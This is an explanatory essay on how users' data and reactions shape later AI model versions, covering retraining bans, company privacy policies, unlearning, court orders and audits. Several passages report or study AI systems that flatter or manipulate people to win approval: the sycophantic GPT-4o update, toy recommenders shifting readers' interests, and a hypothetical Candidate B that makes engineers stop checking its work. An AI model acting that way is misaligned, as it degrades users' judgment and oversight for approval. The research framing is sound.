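The nearest case is a rule about how to treat people. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt gave a female name, then trained student models on number lists the teacher wrote, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French 23.5 percent of the time when given a female name and never when given a male name or no name. Most of the experiment trained students on the teacher's probabilities. With the teacher's text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists and got a rate of at most 17 percent. Still, a model can inherit a habit of treating one group differently even when no reviewer could find that habit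 in the training data.

The habits that matter most for the solver can pass from one version to the next by ordinary imitation, without a hidden path. If version 1 has learned that neat tables win approval, its answers will contain them, and version 2 will learn to write them by imitating those answers.

### Developers' decisions

Developers learn about their users too, and can build what they learn into the next version. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes Clio, an Anthropic system that uses a layer of AI assistants to find patterns in conversations, so that people can study usage less directly. If a developer learned this way that 150 of the firm's 200 engineers skip a certain check, it could have version 2 do the check itself, or have it stop mentioning the check because engineers find the reminder annoying. Either change would put knowledge of engineers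 into the product without training the model on anything they wrote.

A developer also chooses which of several candidate models to release. A single choice conveys only a few bits of information about users, but it can still favor a model for its effect on people, even if nobody designed the model to have that effect. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users liked it, but OpenAI had also trained the update on users' ratings, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of the release choice.

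### Selection among learners that don't look ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is about changes that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can score higher by making better predictions or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. Changing readers doesn't help a learner that considers only the present step, because the benefit comes later. Krueger et al. call the incentive *hidden* from such a learner and ask what might reveal it.

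The experiments have two loops. In the **inner loop**, each learner adjusts itself to get more reward at the present step and gives no weight to future reward. The **outer loop** is *population-based training*, which developers normally use to find good training settings. It runs many learners side by side. After each *interval*, a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, then slightly changes every learner's settings.

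The researchers built very simple *unit tests* in which a learner would certainly pursue the hidden incentive if it could detect it. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
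|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the present step but loses a full point at the next one. A learner that considers only the present step should therefore defect every time, which is what the researchers wanted. Cooperating represents what they wanted to prevent, a learner giving up something now to change the conditions it will face later.

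Learners without the outer loop almost always defected, as intended. With the outer loop and a large population, they often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the rewards or set any learner to look ahead. The inner loop pushes every learner toward defecting. But a learner that always cooperates gets 0 at each step, while one that always defects gets −½, so the outer loop copies the cooperators when it compares results.

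This became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner. The problem appeared even when the interval was a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The problem can also arise without an outer loop. One standard learning method that had none cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

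The researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers trained twenty recommenders only to predict clicks. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but their readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed more quickly. Among equally accurate recommenders, the outer loop caused larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60 percent, so only the fairly accurate ones exploited their influence on readers.

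The proposed remedy is **context swapping**. Krueger and colleagues made one copy of the environment for each learner and moved every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that gives something up to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them. In the unit tests, swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and an interval of one step. In the news recommender, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shifts in readers' interests. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that setting because the copies grow apart and the best behavior comes to differ between them.

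The systems in these experiments were tiny. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single number determined the learner's behavior, and the recommender had one layer of 100 artificial neurons. The researchers also built the effect on readers into the toy environment, which they call an extremely crude picture of reality. The experiments can't show how often selection changes real users. They do show that selection across runs can favor an effect on people that no learner optimizes for within a single step or episode.

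### Choosing version 2 of the solver

Suppose the solver's developer trains two candidates on computer-generated bracket problems and scores them only on whether the brackets hold. Neither candidate trains on a conversation with an engineer. The developer then gives each candidate to 100 of the 200 engineers for six months, and every episode starts with an empty context.

Candidate A lists its assumptions and asks the engineer to check them. Because of chance differences in training, Candidate B gives a confident answer without a list. In the first month, engineers accept 80 percent of A's answers and 78 percent of B's, because a few of them want the list. The engineers who use B then lose the habit of checking, and their acceptance rate rises by two points a month. By the sixth month it is 88 percent, while A's is still 80. The developer sees that engineers now prefer B and releases it as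 version 2.

The developer chose B because it had made engineers careless, without knowing that this was the reason. Nobody had taught B anything about engineers, and B never planned to make them careless. If the developer creates the next candidates by varying B and chooses among them the same way, the habit can grow stronger with each version. A reward cutoff like the one in BoMAI would not prevent this, because the developer compares candidates over six months of episodes.

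Context swapping would help in this example. If the two groups of engineers exchanged candidates every week, those who had stopped checking B's answers would also accept A's more readily, and B would lose most of its advantage. Swapping would not help when a candidate's answers are more appealing at first sight, for example because they include a neat table, since that advantage moves with the candidate from group to group. To avoid rewarding such appeal, the developer would have to choose using a measure that engineers' opinions can't affect, such as how many brackets crack. That takes longer to find out than whether engineers are satisfied.

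## What does a ban on retraining on user data stop?

Candidate B was never trained on an engineer's conversation, so the developer could truthfully advertise "no training on user data". But the engineers' reactions still determined which model was released to them. This promise can rule out very little or a great deal, depending on which channels between model versions it covers.

### Five bans, from narrow to wide

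The narrowest rule is a *text ban*, which forbids training on the words of users' conversations. It blocks the best-documented way for facts about one person to reach a later model. An engineer's name, or a question about how to hide an error, can't get from the logs into the new weights. The developer also loses real examples of what people ask. That loss is fairly small for the solver's developer, because a computer can generate bracket problems and check the answers. It would be larger for the developer of a general chatbot, since nobody can predict everything that hundreds of millions of people will want to know.

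Under a text ban alone, the developer could delete every conversation and keep one line about each answer, such as "contained a table; thumbs-up". At 240 episodes each, the 200 engineers would produce 48,000 of these lines a year, plenty to teach a model that tables win approval. A *feedback ban* prevents this by also forbidding training on ratings, edits and other reactions. But it also stops the developer from training on real corrections. For example, an engineer who changes a 4 mm weld to 6 mm may be fixing a mistake that the developer's own tests missed.

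A *derived-data ban* extends to anything a developer makes from conversations and reactions, including summaries, statistics and synthetic examples. Otherwise the developer could have a model rewrite each conversation as an invented problem that teaches the same lesson, then train on the result. The ban also has to cover the answers of any older model trained on user data, because a new model that imitates those answers learns to behave like the older model. A developer that has trained on user data for years might then have to stop using its best model to train new ones.

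The developer could obey all of this and still release Candidate B. A *selection ban* closes this loophole by forbidding the developer to choose among candidate models based on how users react to them. But it also discards valuable evidence, because trials with real users expose failures that laboratory tests miss. As a compromise, the developer could be allowed to reject a candidate because of complaints, but not to choose one because users liked it. This fails if the developer keeps submitting candidates until one draws no complaints, since that also favors answers people don't object to.

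The widest rule adds a *transcript ban*, which covers conversations people have published or a developer collects from the web. It closes the route by which WildChat users' messages reached models they had never used, and the possible route through answers people post on forums. No developer could follow it perfectly, because AI-written text usually has no label. A strict filter would throw out a lot of good human writing, and a lax one would let conversations through. Even under all five bans, the solver would keep what it learned about people from books, forums and other human writing.

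### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

The three companies' rules are near the narrow end of this scale. People with individual accounts can turn on a text ban for their own conversations, with exceptions, and business customers get one by default. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's privacy notice for Gemini.

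| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| What the company may still use after the user says no | Conversations the user rates | Conversations the user rates, or that Anthropic flags for safety review | Chats on which the user sends feedback, and anonymized data made from chats |
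| How long it keeps personal chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not | 18 months by default; 72 hours with "Keep activity" off; up to three years if a person has reviewed them |
| Training on business accounts | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer joins a partner program or a user sends feedback | Only with the customer's permission |

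Users who rate an answer share much more than the rating. If someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-down on the last answer in a 40-message ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation, for up to five years, and unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it. With Gemini, feedback lets Google collect the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that such a small action overrides every other privacy setting. They also reported that Anthropic kept these conversations for ten years, but the limit on Anthropic's current page is five.

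The safety exception is harder for users to predict, because they don't decide when it applies. Anthropic may use a flagged conversation to get better at detecting violations of its rules, including by training models for its safety team. Its consumer terms also allow training to "advance our safety research", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies.

None of the three gives personal users a derived-data ban. Gemini's settings don't control whether Google processes chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. OpenAI promises to delete a cleared chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Users who opt out of training in ChatGPT must change a separate setting to stop training on "full environments" in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

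Business customers get more protection, though the wording varies. Google promises organizations that it won't train generative models on their prompts without permission. It also promises not to use ratings to train the models behind these services. Together, these promises amount to a text ban and part of a feedback ban. Google still analyzes ratings in bulk to track users' satisfaction and decide on improvements, which a selection ban would restrict. Edits get less protection than ratings. Google may use anonymized or aggregated records of whether people accept its spelling suggestions, according to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*.

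OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that by default it won't use business data for "training or improving" its models. If "improving" includes choosing between two versions of a model, the promise also rules out using business data to make that choice. The word adds little to "training" if it only means adjusting weights.

Anthropic won't train on business customers' chats unless they join its Development Partner Program, but it may train on anything a user reports through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, according to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*. If the firm had a business account for its 200 engineers, one engineer's click on either button could make a conversation available for training, even though the firm never agreed to share its data.

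### Keeping data without training on it

A retraining ban doesn't require a company to delete user data, so the company can train on the data it keeps if its rules later change. Some business customers therefore negotiate *zero data retention*, under which the company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers.

Zero data retention conflicts with monitoring for misuse. In 2026, Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including for business customers, and its *Covered Models* says zero data retention is unavailable wherever those models are in use. Companies with sensitive data objected. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic had then announced a system meant to combine safeguards against misuse with the privacy of zero retention. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced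 a way to monitor conversations without keeping them. By November 23, Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic didn't train on a personal user's conversations unless the user had explicitly agreed. In August of that year, it asked all personal users to choose whether to allow this, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). New users chose when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up, and after October 8 they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including their use of Claude Code, but not business, government or education accounts.

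Anthropic says it gives users a choice about training on their data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) classes this as training by default, and the consumer terms quoted by ConductAtlas allow training "unless you opt out". The distinction matters because most people keep the default.

The new rules applied only to new or resumed chats. An engineer with a personal account who left last year's chats alone kept them out of training, but asking another question in one of them brought that chat under the new rules. Users can change the setting at any time, and Anthropic won't use deleted conversations in *future* training.

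The choice about training also decided whether Anthropic keeps a conversation for 30 days or five years. If the engineer has 20 chats a month, Anthropic holds about 20 at a time under the shorter period and, after five years, about 1,200 under the longer one. Those 1,200 chats give an intruder, a court or anyone trying to link sessions far more information about the engineer, even if no model ever trains on them.

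For an engineer who refused to let their data be used for retraining, the ban stopped training on their text, with exceptions for feedback and safety review. The refusal didn't affect the other channels. For instance, Anthropic still trains on public internet text, which can include conversations that people have posted.

### What the policies leave unsaid

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies seemed to train on personal users' chats by default, but they had to piece this together, and needed six documents for OpenAI alone. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

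They could not find out how any of the companies stored chat histories, memories and the models' reasoning, or whether all of these were used in training. They also could not tell whether or when a company separated conversations from users' identities. Only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal detail, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

Anthropic has since filled part of this gap. It now states in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it automatically unlinks chats from the user's ID before using them and filters or obscures sensitive data. However, unlinking a chat doesn't remove a name the user typed in it. The Stanford comparison also doesn't cover whether companies use users' reactions to choose between models, so someone who read all 28 documents to find out what each company's ban covers would probably still not know.

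### Why an opt-out can't undo past training

When a user opts out of training, OpenAI stops training on their new conversations. Models already trained on the old ones stay as they are, partly because a developer can't simply subtract one user's effect from the weights.

Imagine a model with a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each example it sees. Anna's example is 4, so the weight moves to 2. Ben's example is 10, so it moves to 6. Anna then asks the developer to remove her data. Her example moved the weight by 2, and subtracting that leaves 4. But if the model had seen only Ben's example, the weight would be 5. Anna's example also changed the starting point for Ben's adjustment, and in a real model it would have done the same for millions of later adjustments to billions of weights. To get 5, the developer has to restore a copy of the weight saved before Anna's example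 and retrain on the examples that came after hers.

Old conversations can also affect future models. Suppose the solver's developer trained version 1 on an engineer's conversations in February, and the engineer opted out in March. Version 2, trained in April to imitate version 1, could still learn from those conversations. Only a derived-data ban would prevent this. Anthropic accepts requests to delete personal data but warns that people's rights over its training data are limited and that acting on such requests is complex.

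*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the effect of particular data without training again from the beginning. Let T(D) be the model trained on a dataset D, and let U be an unlearning method that tries to remove one user, u. Ideally,

P[ U(T(D), u) ∈ S ] ≈ P[ T(D without u) ∈ S ]

for every set S of possible models, so that nobody could tell the result from a model that had never trained on that user's data. Retraining from scratch achieves this but costs as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, and their developers then test whether the model still produces the unwanted information. Passing such a test shows that those particular questions didn't bring it out. It doesn't show that the information has gone, and in some experiments a little further training on related text has brought it back.

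Even if the solver perfectly unlearned one engineer's data, its general knowledge of engineers would barely change, because it learned the same things from the other 199. An alternative is to keep the effects of different people's data separate from the start. King and colleagues mention models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data is active in the model.

### What regulators and courts have ordered

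A regulator can make a company delete a model as well as the data. King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this in settlements with three companies that used personal information to train AI systems: the photo app Everalbum; the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had collected children's health data; and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition. Deleting a model removes both general and particular knowledge, except what has already passed into other models. When King and colleagues wrote in 2025, the FTC had not yet acted against a developer of large language models for violating privacy. A regulator might well hesitate to order the deletion of such a model, because it costs far more to replace than a photo app's face recognizer.

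According to Mireshghallah and Li, European action required X to delete data it had processed for its chatbot Grok between May and August 2024, but only for European users. They add that nobody can remove processed data from the models that trained on it.

Courts can also force a company to keep data. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve data from ChatGPT's personal users and from its developer interface indefinitely, even if users deleted it. Mireshghallah and Li, writing that autumn, described the option to delete as only nominal. The general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, and OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion rule applies again. The order didn't cancel anyone's opt-out from training, because it covered only storage.

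The dispute over those logs continues. In July 2026 the newspapers accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers, and they asked the court to punish it (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

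### The arguments for and against training on users

The companies argue that training on real conversations makes models more useful and safer. Anthropic expects it to improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate, so that they flag fewer harmless conversations. OpenAI argues that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate and safer. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, argues that more varied conversations help its chatbot serve regional languages and cultures. These benefits are plausible, but the gains that researchers and companies have measured from training on user reactions are mostly modest, and some are gains in how often people accept the work rather than in how often it is right.

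King and colleagues object mainly to the lack of real consent. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which they think uses guilt to keep people from turning it off. People also tell a chatbot more than they would put in a form. Someone with HIV, for example, might also reveal how they were infected. Four of the six companies seemed to include children's chats in training. Business customers' chats are excluded from training by default, but other users have to find the setting themselves, even if they pay for OpenAI's Plus or Pro plans. King and colleagues want the law to require that people opt in, and they want developers to filter personal information out of chats before training.

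Letting users opt in to training would address the privacy objection much better than it would address Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about approval. If 150 of the 200 engineers opt in, what the solver learns from them about winning approval also works on the 50 who refuse.

The safety benefit doesn't necessarily require training the model that talks to users. A developer could train a separate filter on flagged conversations to recognize scams, without changing that model's weights. This would keep much of the improvement in abuse detection that Anthropic hopes for, though the firm would have to trust the developer to keep the filter and the model separate.

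### How could an outsider check?

For now, most customers rely on contracts and audits. OpenAI has passed a SOC 2 audit, in which outside auditors examine a company's security and confidentiality controls, and Google also points to independent auditors. Such an audit can establish who can open the logs. To verify a text ban, auditors would also need to trace what went into each model, including data from the developer's contractors.

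A customer can test whether a company keeps its promise not to train on chats, without the company's help, by planting codes in them. Suppose the customer opens 20 accounts and, for each one, picks a code at random from a separate list of 1,000 similar codes and puts it in a chat. When the next model comes out, the customer checks whether it assigns each planted code a higher probability than the other 999 on its list. If the model never trained on the chats, each planted code has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Three or more of the 20 would rank first by luck only about once in a million tries, so that result would be strong evidence that the company broke its promise.

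A negative result would prove much less. If training leaves a detectable trace of only 2 percent of such codes, a company that trained on every chat would still have a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of passing a test with 20 codes. The test also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which a company may not provide. And it can detect only training on the text itself, not on feedback such as a thumbs-up, which carries no code.

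The firm could instead keep its data from ever reaching the developer. It could run a model with public weights on its own computers, which King and colleagues recommend for privacy, or use a service such as Tinfoil, which runs models inside secure hardware and lets customers verify that their data stays private. Either way, the firm could check that its conversations stay private instead of relying on a promise. Neither option would stop an engineer from posting an answer on a forum, or from telling the developer in a survey which version the team liked best.

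Sometimes only a court can find out what a company has kept. The newspapers suing OpenAI had asked for 120 million chat logs and settled for 20 million. According to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), an OpenAI engineer then allegedly revealed in court-ordered testimony that the company had assembled about 78 million anonymized conversations for its own use before the suit began. OpenAI allegedly did this to measure copyright infringement, not to train a model. But ChatGPT's users could not have learned from their settings that the collection existed.

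A selection ban would be the hardest to verify, because choosing Candidate B over Candidate A leaves no trace of the engineers in B's weights. Auditors would have to see every candidate the developer considered, the scores it compared and the reasons it recorded for its choice. They would also have to check that nobody had looked at the engineers' ratings before recording those reasons.
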